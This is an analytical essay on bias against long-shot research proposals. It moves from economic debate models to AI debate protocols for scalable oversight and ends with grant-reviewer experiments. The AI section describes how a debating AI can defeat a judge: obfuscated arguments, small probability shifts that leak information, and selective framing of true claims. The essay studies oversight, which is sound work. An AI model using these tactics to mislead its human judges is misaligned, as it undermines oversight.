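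Real judges don't use numbered tables, however, and simpler rules can do worse. Suppose the second speaker has to answer one Far Eastern city with another, and a city elsewhere with another city elsewhere. This rule makes seven mistakes, the fewest of any rule for a two-sided debate that uses only those two categories. A judge who hears only one speaker and asks for two cities from the same category makes four. Adding an opponent can therefore make decisions worse if the judge interprets the replies crudely.

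What a judge can infer from a reply also depends on what the debater could have said instead. When a skeptic asks for a current result and the proponent talks about the distant future, a judge used to ordinary debates will take the reply as an admission that the project is weak. That inference is sound if a good project would have had a current result. Otherwise, a proponent with an excellent project would have had to give the same reply.

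### When two of the aspects lie in the future

An invented variant, which is not in Glazer and Rubinstein's paper, shows what can happen when some arguments can't be proved. There are again five aspects and 32 states, but aspects 4 and 5 concern the future, so the proponent can't prove that they are favorable even when they are. For simplicity, the judge has time to hear all the available proof on aspects 1, 2 and 3.

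A judge who wants proof that the proponent has a majority will ask for three proved arguments. The proponent can supply them only if aspects 1, 2 and 3 are all favorable, which is true in 4 of the 16 states where the proponent deserves to win. The judge never approves a bad project, but rejects good ones in the other 12 states.

Suppose instead that the judge requires two of the first three aspects to be favorable. The proponent wins undeservedly in the 3 states where exactly two of them are favorable and both future aspects are unfavorable. The proponent loses undeservedly in the 3 states where only one of them is favorable but both future aspects are favorable. This rule leads to 6 mistakes, compared with 12 under the stricter rule, and no rule based only on the first three aspects leads to fewer.

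The stricter rule performs badly because every aspect that nobody can prove counts as favoring the skeptic. It sounds more neutral because it requires the proponent to prove what the decision depends on.

However, the comparison assumes that the future aspects are as likely to turn out well as badly, which a skeptic could dispute for long shots. If each future aspect favors the proponent with probability q, independently of the other, a proponent with two proved aspects deserves to win with probability 1 − (1 − q)², which is above one half only if q is above about 0.29. Below that, the judge will make fewer mistakes by insisting on all three. The strict rule is therefore right only if the judge has good reason to be pessimistic about the future aspects, beyond the fact that nobody has proved them.

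### Spiegler's argument from a more modest reform

Spiegler (2000), in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias in Multi-Issue Decision Problems*, found a bias against ambitious proposals that has a source other than the proponent's lack of proof. For example, one politician wants to change both the capital income tax and the inheritance tax because the current system is inefficient. Another replies that changing the inheritance tax alone would fix the inefficiency. Nobody has proposed this smaller reform, the public can't choose it, and it would also change the current system. Yet most listeners would count the reply in favor of keeping the current system.

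Spiegler gives a similar example from an academic seminar. A speaker presents a theory that drops several assumptions of the standard model and explains some puzzling facts. Someone in the audience objects that a theory dropping only one assumption could explain at least some of them.

In the model, debaters argue by example. They argue for a proposal by describing a version of it that has a desirable feature, such as efficiency, and against a proposal by arguing for its negation. The negation of "change both taxes" is "leave at least one of them alone", so an efficient reform of the inheritance tax alone is an argument against the full reform. It is equally an argument against the status quo, because the negation of "change neither tax" is "change at least one".

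The model has three main assumptions. First, the result depends only on which features the debaters can cite for and against each side's position. Second, a side that would win a separate debate on each tax also wins the debate on both. Third, if the two sides differ only in that one defends the status quo, that side wins.

To see how the bias arises, suppose first that either small reform would be efficient by itself. In a debate about the capital income tax alone, the reformer can cite an efficient system that changes it. The opponent can cite an efficient system that leaves it alone and changes the inheritance tax instead. Neither side has an advantage on efficiency, so the status quo wins. It wins the debate about the inheritance tax for the same reason, and therefore also wins the debate about both. Now suppose that only the inheritance tax reform would be efficient by itself. The model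 includes only the fact that an efficient alternative exists, not which one it is. The debaters can therefore cite the same features for and against the full reform and the status quo as before, so the status quo must win again. If neither small reform were efficient, the full reform could win.

Spiegler also proved more generally that in a debate on two issues with a status quo, the outcome depends only on the arguments against each position. This applies only to arguments that point to an alternative. In an extended version of the model, a debater can also describe a case in which the proposal itself fails, but such objections can't overturn a result that the alternatives have already settled. Field experiments suggest that grant reviewers give criticism more weight than praise, but most of their criticism is about ways the proposal itself could fail, so the model does not explain why they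 weigh it more heavily.

In a research version, a physicist might want to build a new detector and analyze its data in a new way to explain an anomaly. A skeptic replies that the new analysis might explain the anomaly using old data. If nobody has applied to reanalyze the old data, a judge persuaded by the reply will fund neither project, and the anomaly will remain unexplained.

This may still be the right decision. If somebody could reanalyze the old data within a year, the judge should probably wait for the result before paying for a detector, just as it makes sense to run L's pilot before its second stage. The reply is misleading only if the smaller project is not going to happen. Spiegler's model assumes that it cannot happen, but a funder can often request it.

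Some of the model's other assumptions fit research better than others. The model has no probabilities, so an alternative with a 2% chance of explaining the anomaly counts as much as one with a 50% chance. This describes a hurried panel discussion fairly well, but not a judge who asks for estimates. The bias also arises only when a smaller alternative would work by itself. If the detector and the analysis are useless without each other, the skeptic has nothing to cite. The tie-breaking assumption is only a default verdict, which a funder can change.

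Spiegler traces the bias to an inconsistency that many debates allow. For example, when the topic is the capital income tax, the opponent recommends changing only the inheritance tax, and when the topic is the inheritance tax, the same opponent recommends changing only the capital income tax. In each debate, the opponent relies on an example that they argue against in the other. Spiegler shows that if the same feature can't support both small reforms, and neither side has the advantage of being the status quo, a judge can decide consistently on the positive arguments alone. Under some further assumptions, the side with the single most important feature then wins. In practice, a judge could ask the opponent to name one smaller project and say whether they would support it if somebody proposed it.

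### Why promises need some proof

Even a judge who worries about losing good projects shouldn't take the proponent's word about the future, mainly because someone with a worthless project could say the same things. A proponent wants the money whether the chance of a promising sign is 10% or zero, and will say whatever gets it. The survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues makes the general point that someone who wants the same decision whatever the facts are can't credibly communicate anything without evidence.

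Unproved claims can be useful if the other side can refute the false ones. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a debate in which the proponent names three favorable aspects without proving any of them, and the skeptic wins only by proving that one of the claims is false. This debate produces no mistakes, because the skeptic can always refute a dishonest proponent and can never refute an honest one who has three favorable aspects. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a similar model by Lipman and Seppi, in which a lawyer can't prove how much damage a client did but can disprove any false figure. The opposing lawyer then does best by stating the true figure.

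This method fails when the claims are about the future. In the invented variant, suppose that neither side can prove anything about aspects 4 and 5. The proponent will always claim both, along with any one of the first three that is favorable, and the skeptic will be unable to refute this case. The proponent wins in 28 of the 32 states but deserves to win in only 16. That makes 12 mistakes, as many as when the judge asked for three proofs, but now they all favor the proponent.

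Accepting promises also attracts people who would not otherwise have applied. Suppose a judge will fund any proposal like L if its proponent says the chance of a promising sign is 10%. This is true for some applicants, but for the others the real chance is zero. As before, L beats S only if it is more than 40% likely to be sound, so if there are three invented proposals for every two sound ones, the judge gains nothing by choosing long shots over S. If the proportion of invented proposals is any higher, the judge should reject all the long shots, including the sound ones. Honest proponents therefore have good reason to want a burden of proof, as long as they can meet it.

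Proponents with a sound proposal can't prove that L will work, but they may be able to accept terms that would deter someone with an invented one. For example, the judge could ask every proponent to pay 0.1 toward the pilot and offer them 2 if the sign appears. A proponent with a real 10% chance expects to gain 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1, while one with no chance is certain to lose 0.1. The scheme costs the judge an average of 0.1 per sound proposal, reducing L's value from 3.5 to 3.4. It works only if proponents can afford the payment and can't fake the sign, and it doesn't deter those who sincerely overestimate their chances.

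A burden of proof is useful because people can otherwise make promises they don't have to back up, but the proponent need not always carry all of it. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof in the way that brings out the most information.

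Which side bears the burden of proof can affect whether a party presents evidence at all. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) consider a patient who sues a doctor but has only limited evidence of negligence. If the court will rule against the doctor on this evidence alone, a doctor with a good defense will present it, so silence suggests that the doctor has none. If the court will rule for the doctor on the same evidence, even a careful doctor has no reason to pay for a defense, so silence reveals nothing and the patient's evidence remains too weak. Either practice is therefore justified once doctors expect it, and Demougin and Fluet argue that a rule about the burden of proof can help courts settle on the better one.

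A research funder faces a similar choice. If it turns down every long-shot proposal that lacks proof, skeptics have no reason to look for evidence against one. If it instead says it will pay for a cheap pilot unless somebody can point to a failed attempt or a flaw in the method, skeptics who know of one will say so. If nobody objects, that counts in the proposal's favor, at least if the skeptics had the time and expertise to look.

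### How the demand for evidence affects what people propose

Researchers who expect to need evidence will take that into account when they choose a project. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) model a researcher who picks a project in private. A judge reviews the project before its outcome is known. By then, the researcher may have conclusive evidence of how the project will turn out, and so may a challenger who wants the judge to think badly of it. Each reveals their evidence only if it helps their own case. The researcher cares about both the real outcome and the judge's opinion at the review.

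If only the researcher can get evidence, they have an incentive to take too much risk. Suppose one project always yields 4, and another yields 6 or nothing with equal probability. If the judge expects the safe project, a researcher who secretly switches to the risky one can reveal a success and hide a failure, because the judge will still believe a silent researcher has earned 4. A researcher who cares only about the judge's opinion will therefore switch, even though the safe project yields more on average.

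If only the challenger can get evidence, the researcher has an incentive to be too cautious. Suppose the safe project yields 10, and the risky one yields 100 or nothing with equal probability. The judge again expects the safe project. If the researcher switches to the risky project and fails, the challenger will expose the failure. If the researcher succeeds, the challenger will keep quiet, and the judge will still believe the outcome is 10. A researcher who cares only about the judge's opinion therefore stays with a project worth 10 instead of one worth 50 on average.

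The two effects cancel out if the researcher and the challenger are equally likely to have evidence, and the researcher then chooses the project with the best average outcome. When their chances differ, the losses can be large. If the researcher gives equal weight to the real outcome and the judge's opinion, and has a 10% chance of getting evidence while the challenger has a 90% chance, the average outcome can be as low as 58% of the best available. Long shots are often in this position, because missed milestones are easy to document and any success is still years away. A laboratory that controls all the information about its own work has the opposite incentive.

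The timing of evidence matters even without a challenger. Ben-Porath and colleagues also compared projects with the same uncertain outcomes but different chances of producing evidence before the review. A researcher who cares at all about the judge's opinion will never choose a project that is less likely to produce evidence in time. The judge in this model correctly infers what kind of project the researcher has chosen. But the researcher can't prove having chosen a slower project, so the judge couldn't reward that choice.

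Advisers can have a similar problem even if they mostly want what the judge wants. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows the value of several projects and agrees with the judge about which is best, but cares less than the judge about what else the money could do. If the judge is tempted to spend the money elsewhere, the adviser tends to recommend a project that looks good, even when both of them would be better off with another. A scientist who knows of several long shots, and fears that the judge will fall back on S, may put forward the one that looks best to the judge. Reviewing past debates would not show the judge what was lost, because nobody would have argued for the better project.

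## What AI debate protocols return on a long-shot research question

The judges in the economic models had limited time but could understand any argument they heard. The judge of an AI debate may not understand every argument, and depends on the two AI systems to narrow the question to something small enough to check. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, each system then does best by arguing truthfully, an outcome called an honest equilibrium. If the skeptic still has an advantage in that equilibrium, it can't come from lying.

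### Following one line of argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. One AI system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and another, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or temperatures, but if both always make their best available point, the judge can decide the whole question from the last point in dispute.

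Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a trillion and how many of those are below half a trillion. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half in two, Bob picks again, and after forty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

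The proof assumes that Bob can always find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how Alice can prevent this, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. But he can't identify which one without factoring the number, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough.

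### Checking one step of a written plan

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making Alice write out every step of her argument. In the paper's example, a researcher writes a plan for reviewing whether caffeine helps college students learn: find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Alice carries out the plan while Bob follows her work. If he thinks a step is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge checks only that step.

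Some steps need human judgment, and people disagree, so Alice states how likely a person is to say that, for example, a certain study is flawed. If she says 3/4 and Bob objects, a panel of raters answers the question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob doesn't object, Alice randomly records a yes with probability 3/4 or a no with probability 1/4, then goes on to the next step. The debaters generate the random number together so that neither can control it.

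How accurate Alice's probabilities must be depends on how much small errors can add up. A plan with thousands of steps could reach the wrong conclusion even if every probability were only slightly off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the plan to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ always changes the chance of a final yes by less than Kδ. The judge sets d = 150K, rounded up, and collects 192 d² ln 100 human answers to the disputed question. Alice loses if her probability differs from the average of those answers by 1/(4d) or more.

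The correct answer is yes if the plan, properly carried out, would end in yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it would do so less than one third of the time. Whatever the opponent does, an honest Alice gets a yes verdict at least 3/5 of the time when the correct answer is yes, and an honest Bob keeps yes verdicts to at most 2/5 when it is no. The judge can make both results more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. Each side therefore does best by being honest, as long as the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and a sufficiently patient person could have checked the whole argument.

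The theorem also assumes that the human answers are correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe that such analyses treat human judgments "as defining what is correct". Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that people are fallible but leave open what happens if the raters are wrong about some questions.

### Three honest answers about the same project

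These theorists don't discuss research funding. The rest of this section applies their protocols to the long shot L and the steady project S from the running example, and the conclusions about L and S are not theirs.

A judge could ask at least three questions about L.

| Question | Calculation | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will L succeed? | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance | No |
| Is L worth funding to completion? | 0.05 × 100 − 6 = −1 | No |
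| Is L's pilot worth more than S? | 3.5 against 0.8 | Yes |

Two honest debaters would agree on all three answers. But a funder who asks only whether L will succeed, is told no, and picks S gives up 2.7 on average, even though nobody has lied or hidden anything. The question is natural because it is the right one to ask about a computer program or a proof, which is usually of little use unless it works.

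The original version of debate is less exposed to this problem because the debaters propose their own answers. If the judge asks which project to fund and Bob says S, Alice can reply "L's pilot, stopping if the sign doesn't appear", as Bob answered Alaska with Bali. The judge then has to compare the two. The later theorems are about yes-or-no questions, and a debate on a yes-or-no question about L alone may never cover S or the possibility of stopping.

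Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. "Nobody knows" is a reasonable answer to whether L will succeed, but the funding decision then follows the default verdict.

### When the last step is an estimate

Suppose the judge asks the useful question, whether L's pilot is worth more than S. The debaters agree about the costs, the prize and the 50% chance that the second stage will work after a promising sign. They disagree only about whether p, the chance of the sign, is above the break-even value of 4%. Alice says it is 10% and Bob says it is 3%. The judge could check the last number in the prime-counting debate, but can only ask people what they think p is.

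The protocol needs yes-or-no answers, but if the judge asked whether the sign would appear, raters who all gave it a 10% chance would all say no. Instead, each rater could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and say yes if their estimate of the chance is higher than the number. The chance of a yes then equals the raters' average estimate. Suppose the plan collects twelve such answers and ends in yes if at least one is yes. If the average estimate is 10%, the plan ends in yes 72% of the time, so the correct answer is yes. If the average is 3%, it ends in yes only 31% of the time, so the correct answer is no.

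Suppose that one in ten pilots like this would show the sign, but the raters are cautious and lower their estimates to 3%. If Alice says 10% and Bob objects, she will lose because the raters will side with him. Honesty in this game means correctly reporting what the raters would say, so the honest verdict is to reject L, and Alice counts as dishonest for saying 10% even though it is the better estimate of p.

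An overestimate by the raters would also affect the verdict. If the real chance were 3% and the raters said 10%, the honest verdict would favor L. The theorem doesn't make underestimates more likely than overestimates. In this example, though, the funder loses 2.7 on average from the underestimate and only 0.45 from the overestimate.

More raters would not help. The twelve-answer plan has K = 12, because changing the probability of each answer by δ changes the chance of at least one yes by at most 12δ. Another plan might have a smaller K, but any plan that separates 10% from 3% needs a K of at least 4.8, since the chance of a final yes has to rise by 1/3 while p rises by only 0.07. Separating a 90% chance of success from a 30% chance could be done with a single answer, with a K of about 1.

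| K | Alice's permitted error, 1/(4d) | Human answers to settle one dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
| 5 | 1/3,000 | 497 million |
| 12 | 1/7,200 | 2.9 billion |

No funder would question 2.9 billion people. The constants are large because the proof was meant to show that the number of answers doesn't have to grow with the length of the plan, and a practical version would accept a rougher check. But the number does grow with the square of K, and K is large whenever a small difference in probability changes the decision. Such differences are common in long shots, while a judge of S mostly has to tell a high chance of success from a low one. The 2.9 billion answers would also all be opinions, so they would give a very precise measure of people's average estimate, 3%, but no evidence about how often pilots like L's show the sign.

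A smaller K would be enough if the judge asked each rater directly whether p is above 4%, but this can change the verdict. Suppose eight of ten raters think p is 2% and the other two think it is 42%. Their average is 10%, which favors L, but only two would say p is above 4%, so the judge would reject L if it asked the direct question. New directions often divide people this way, so a funder should decide in advance whether to use the average or the majority.

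Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, reached a similar result with a simpler model. Their debaters know everything but can reveal only a limited number of facts to the judge, who starts with prior beliefs and updates them correctly. Each debater does best by giving the answer the judge will believe at the end. The debate leads to the truth if there is time to reveal every relevant fact. If no fact bearing on p can be revealed before the decision, the judge's estimate doesn't change. Two debaters who know that p is 10% would then tell a judge who began at 3% that it is 3%.

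### Mistakes that raters share

Averaging removes most of the error when raters make independent mistakes, some too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error they share. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research on making AI systems safe contains many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Estimating the chance that an untried research direction will work seems to be such a task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

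AI systems that learn from debates can make such errors worse. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will decide. They studied debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts. For any m above 1, they constructed problems that the debaters could learn with only m mistakes if every verdict was right. If k verdicts were wrong, the number of mistakes grew at least in proportion to m × k. The wrong verdicts in their model can err in either direction, but if a few judges rejected sound long shots out of caution, the debaters could learn to argue against many more such claims.

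Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a way to protect against judges' errors. Suppose people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that share, and Alice wins only if her conclusion survives whatever he changes.

This would protect a judge from an argument that depended on one bad answer, but it would also hurt the case for L, which depends on one good answer, the value of p. Because p is only one of all the questions that people might have to judge, Bob could change it to 2% and use almost none of his allowance. If Alice instead had to prove that L was not worth funding, Bob could change p to 20% and she would lose that debate too. The protection therefore works against whichever side has the burden of proof, which in research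 funding is usually the proponent.

In the comments on Irving's proposal, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The replies suggested checking people's answers against those of larger and more expert teams, or raising ε until the AI systems stopped making useful progress and then lowering it a little. Larger teams might help with p if their expertise made their estimates better. The second method would set ε by how high it could go before useful progress stopped, rather than by how often people were wrong.

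### Arguments in which every step matters

Writing out a complete argument may be impractical for a large research project. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the debaters go into detail on only part of the argument, as in the original game. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than find a false one. Alice picks a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of his error, and the amount at stake grows with each round.

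In the dispute about the large number, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, one of which contains a factor. Neither she nor Bob knows which, so Bob gives each range a 1% chance of containing it. Alice will probably pick an empty range, where Bob's estimate is wrong by only one percentage point. She then gains almost nothing, and Bob beats the false argument without finding the flaw.

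But Bob can cast doubt on a true argument in the same way, by making his estimate for each subclaim slightly too low. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if small doubts about her subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An early version of their paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of them later found and corrected the error.

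For example, suppose Alice claims that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn her claim, a critic would have to discredit one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those on her side, so ρ = 4. But if a conclusion requires all of n subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ = n.

If Alice has a stable argument and the AI systems can answer every subclaim in it, she can win honestly against any Bob. If her answer is wrong, an honest Bob can keep her average reward low with a manageable multiple of her computation, even if her argument is unstable. When nearly all questions have such a stable, answerable argument, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response.

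*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this guarantee. Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument exceeds a set limit on ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that could affect the conclusion most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If her original answer was wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of reaching a false subclaim at each level, so a two-level debate exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ². Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. The paper also proves that no protocol limited to asking human judges questions could use substantially fewer questions.

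A limit on ρ can make Alice lose when she argues for L, even if her whole argument is true. Suppose her case depends on five claims: the sign is likely enough, the second stage is likely enough to work, the prize is large enough, the costs will stay within the budget, and the funder will stop if the pilot fails. Then ρ is 5, and she loses if the limit is 4.

A debater who correctly says that L isn't worth funding has no such difficulty. One false claim among the five is enough to support that conclusion, which changes only if every false claim turns out to be true, so ρ is 1. The backers of S also have a stable argument. If 90% of similar projects succeeded, a critic would have to discredit four ninths of those successes before most projects counted as failures, which gives ρ = 2.25.

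This asymmetry doesn't help anyone win with a false argument. If Alice says L isn't worth funding when it is, she has to call one of five true claims false, and the judge will catch the error. But if she says it is worth funding, she exceeds the limit. Neither answer can win, so the decision depends on the default verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol "errs on the side of safety" when it rejects a true but unstable argument. That policy is sensible for code that could do damage, because a rejection only creates some extra work. It is less obviously safe for research, where rejecting a sound L does more harm than funding a hopeless one.

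The judge could raise the limit to 5. In a debate with two levels, this would lower the guaranteed chance of exposing a false answer from 1 in 16 to 1 in 25, a moderate loss that the judge can make up for with more debates. Alternatively, the proponent may be able to find a more stable argument. If any one of five independent methods could produce the sign, a critic would have to refute all five, and that part of the argument would have ρ = 1. A long shot with several possible routes to success is therefore much easier to defend than one that needs a series of steps to go right, even if both have the same chance of succeeding.

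Zhang and colleagues' protocol, in which a person reviews a single AI system's answer, would be less favorable to L. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. For instance, if a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, a reviewer who tests one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of noticing. The reviewer accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it if time runs out. Before the pilot, nobody can say how likely any check is to expose a false estimate of p. The reviewer would therefore run out of time and reject L without having found anything wrong with it.

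### What honest debaters can still choose

A debater can usually reach even a correct verdict in several ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance, although the judge didn't ask about that. Honest debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

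Holland and colleagues analyzed one form of this freedom in the doubly-efficient protocol. If Alice shifts every probability she reports by less than 1/(16d), her chance of winning hardly changes, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal a lot about something outside the question. As a partial remedy, they let Bob object to a consistent drift across several rounds. With a window of 100 rounds, he can detect a drift about a tenth as large as he could in one round, but the judge has to do more work.

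Such shifts don't threaten L, because with K = 12 they have to be smaller than 1 in 28,800, far too small to turn 10% into 3%. Which true claims Bob chooses matters more. Suppose the question is whether L will succeed. Bob can justify the correct answer, no, by pointing out that the sign will appear only one time in ten, or by describing one failed project in the field after another. Both lead to the same verdict, but a judge who has heard about the failures may be less willing to pay for a pilot afterwards. Checking for drift won't reveal this effect, because all the probabilities Bob reports are correct.

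Alice could correct the impression by mentioning the value of the prize, but she has no reason to if the verdict depends only on whether L will succeed. She does have a reason if the judge asks whether the pilot is worth more than S. We can rely on debaters to expose an omission only if it affects who wins, which is another reason to have them debate the actual decision.

The proponent can likewise choose examples from the rare long shots that succeeded. But if 95% of projects like L fail, the skeptic has about nineteen real failures to cite for each real success the proponent can cite. The debate's designer can reduce the effect by giving the raters the complete record before they estimate p, instead of letting the debaters choose examples from it.

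### What a calibrated judge would need

A defender of debate can reply that the problem comes from the judge and the question. A judge is calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated judge who knows as much about L as the debaters do will say that p is 10%. If asked to compare the pilot with S, this judge will value the pilot at 3.5, and an honest debate will favor L. The reply is correct. In theory, honest equilibria have no built-in bias against long shots, as long as the rules don't exclude the proponent's argument for being too sensitive.

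However, the reply is hard for a judge to evaluate. They have to estimate small probabilities accurately, because the decision depends on whether the chance of success is 3% or 10%. They also need a reasonable estimate of what success would be worth, and confidence that the funder will stop if the pilot fails.

Calibration at this level requires a record of results. Suppose the judge knows how 100 similar pilots turned out and takes six or more promising signs as evidence that p is 10% rather than 3%. This rule is wrong about 8% of the time if p is 3%, and about 6% of the time if p is 10%. A hundred outcomes would therefore be much more useful than the 2.9 billion opinions, but a new direction won't have that record.

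Calibration alone isn't enough either. Imagine 100 proposals that all look like L. Thirty are sound, each with a 10% chance of showing a promising sign, and seventy are hopeless, so 3% overall will show the sign. A judge who can't tell them apart and gives each a 3% chance is perfectly calibrated, and will reject them all, including the thirty that are worth 3.5 each. Rejecting them is the right decision given what the judge knows, because a proposal picked at random is worth only 0.35.

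Honest debate can help here even if nobody can prove that any proposal is sound. Suppose skeptics find a checkable flaw in half of the hopeless proposals, such as a method that has already failed elsewhere. Thirty of the remaining 65 proposals are sound, so the average chance of a promising sign rises to 4.6%. Each remaining proposal is now worth about 1.08, which is more than S, so the judge should fund the pilots that the skeptics could not fault.

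## Field experiments with reviewers of research grants

Using skeptics to weed out hopeless proposals works only if the judge gives each criticism the weight it deserves. The judges who choose between projects like L and S are often grant reviewers. Several research teams have tested how these reviewers respond to criticism, novelty and risk. Nearly all of this evidence comes from American medical research.

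### Reviewers who saw lower or higher scores

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments inside two real grant competitions at an American medical school. In all, 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects, producing 761 evaluator-proposal pairs. In the first competition, applicants submitted health problems that computation might help solve, and 12 winners received up to $1,000 each. The second offered five awards of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body. Applicants and evaluators did not know one another's identities.

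Each evaluator read a proposal and gave it an overall score, out of 8 in the first competition and out of 9 in the second. Most of them then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could change their own score. In the first competition, the range was always two or three points above or below the evaluator's own score. In the second, the researchers picked 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 at random, regardless of the evaluator's score, so the range could be below that score, above it or include it.

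A random range of scores carries no information about the proposal, so evaluators who respond to it are responding to the scores alone. With real scores, an evaluator who marked a proposal down might have noticed the same weakness that led other reviewers to score it low. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed anything.

Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. But assignment was not fully random, because an evaluator who began at 8 could never see a higher range and one who began at 2 could never see a lower one. The difference may therefore partly reflect how generous or severe the evaluators were. Lane and colleagues repeated the comparison using only evaluators with middling initial scores, who could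 have been shown either range.

| Reviews compared | After lower scores | After higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 723 reviews with invented scores | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| 430 with a middling initial score | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| The same 430, adjusted for initial score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| 305 of them, comparing each evaluator's own reviews | −0.91 | +0.51 |

In the second row, the gap between the two effects is only 0.06 points, within the estimates' statistical uncertainty. The gap widens again in the last row, but those estimates are much less precise. Criticism probably moved these evaluators more than praise did, though the headline figures may overstate the difference.

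### What the reviewers went looking for

In the second competition, evaluators also had to explain why they had or had not changed their scores. Lane and colleagues sorted 286 of these explanations by topic. When evaluators had seen scores lower than their own, 84.6% of the comments were about the proposal's merits, such as its impact, methods or feasibility. The figure was 73.9% when they had seen higher scores and 61.7% when they had seen scores that agreed with theirs. Most of the other comments were short statements of confidence or agreement, such as "I stand by my initial score."

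Evaluators commented on impact more than any other topic, whichever scores they had seen, but most of their comments on it were critical. One evaluator gave a proposal a 5, then saw scores ranging from 1 to 3. The evaluator objected that the applicants had not explained how they would control for another factor that affects gut microbes, decided that the clinical impact would be minimal, and lowered the score to 3.

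The researchers drew the ranges at random, so there is no reason to think that the proposals with low ranges had more flaws than the others. The evaluators of the low-range proposals seem to have looked harder for flaws and found them. Such a second look is likely to hurt a long-shot proposal, because evaluators can point to a missing control but not to the discovery that would justify the project.

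It can still be reasonable for reviewers to respond more strongly to criticism. Applicants advertise their strengths, so a reviewer learns little from a colleague's high score, while a low score may mean that the colleague spotted something the reviewer missed. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists also treat criticism as a sign of expertise. They add that reviewers may carry over a habit from refereeing finished papers, where the authors have already shown the work's strengths and the referee's job is to find its faults. That habit suits proposals less well, since nobody yet knows their real strengths or weaknesses.

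An asymmetry of this size would not by itself make most long shots lose to steady projects. Suppose a group of reviewers all put L's chance of a promising sign at 5%, which makes L worth 1.25, against 0.8 for the steady project S. Half of them then hear that colleagues gave a lower estimate, and half hear that colleagues gave a higher one. If the first half lower their estimates by 1 percentage point and the second half raise theirs by 0.6, roughly the ratio in the table's first row, the average falls to 4.8% and L is still worth 1.16. L would lose to S only if the initial estimate were close to the break-even value of 4%, or if the reviewers went through several such exchanges.

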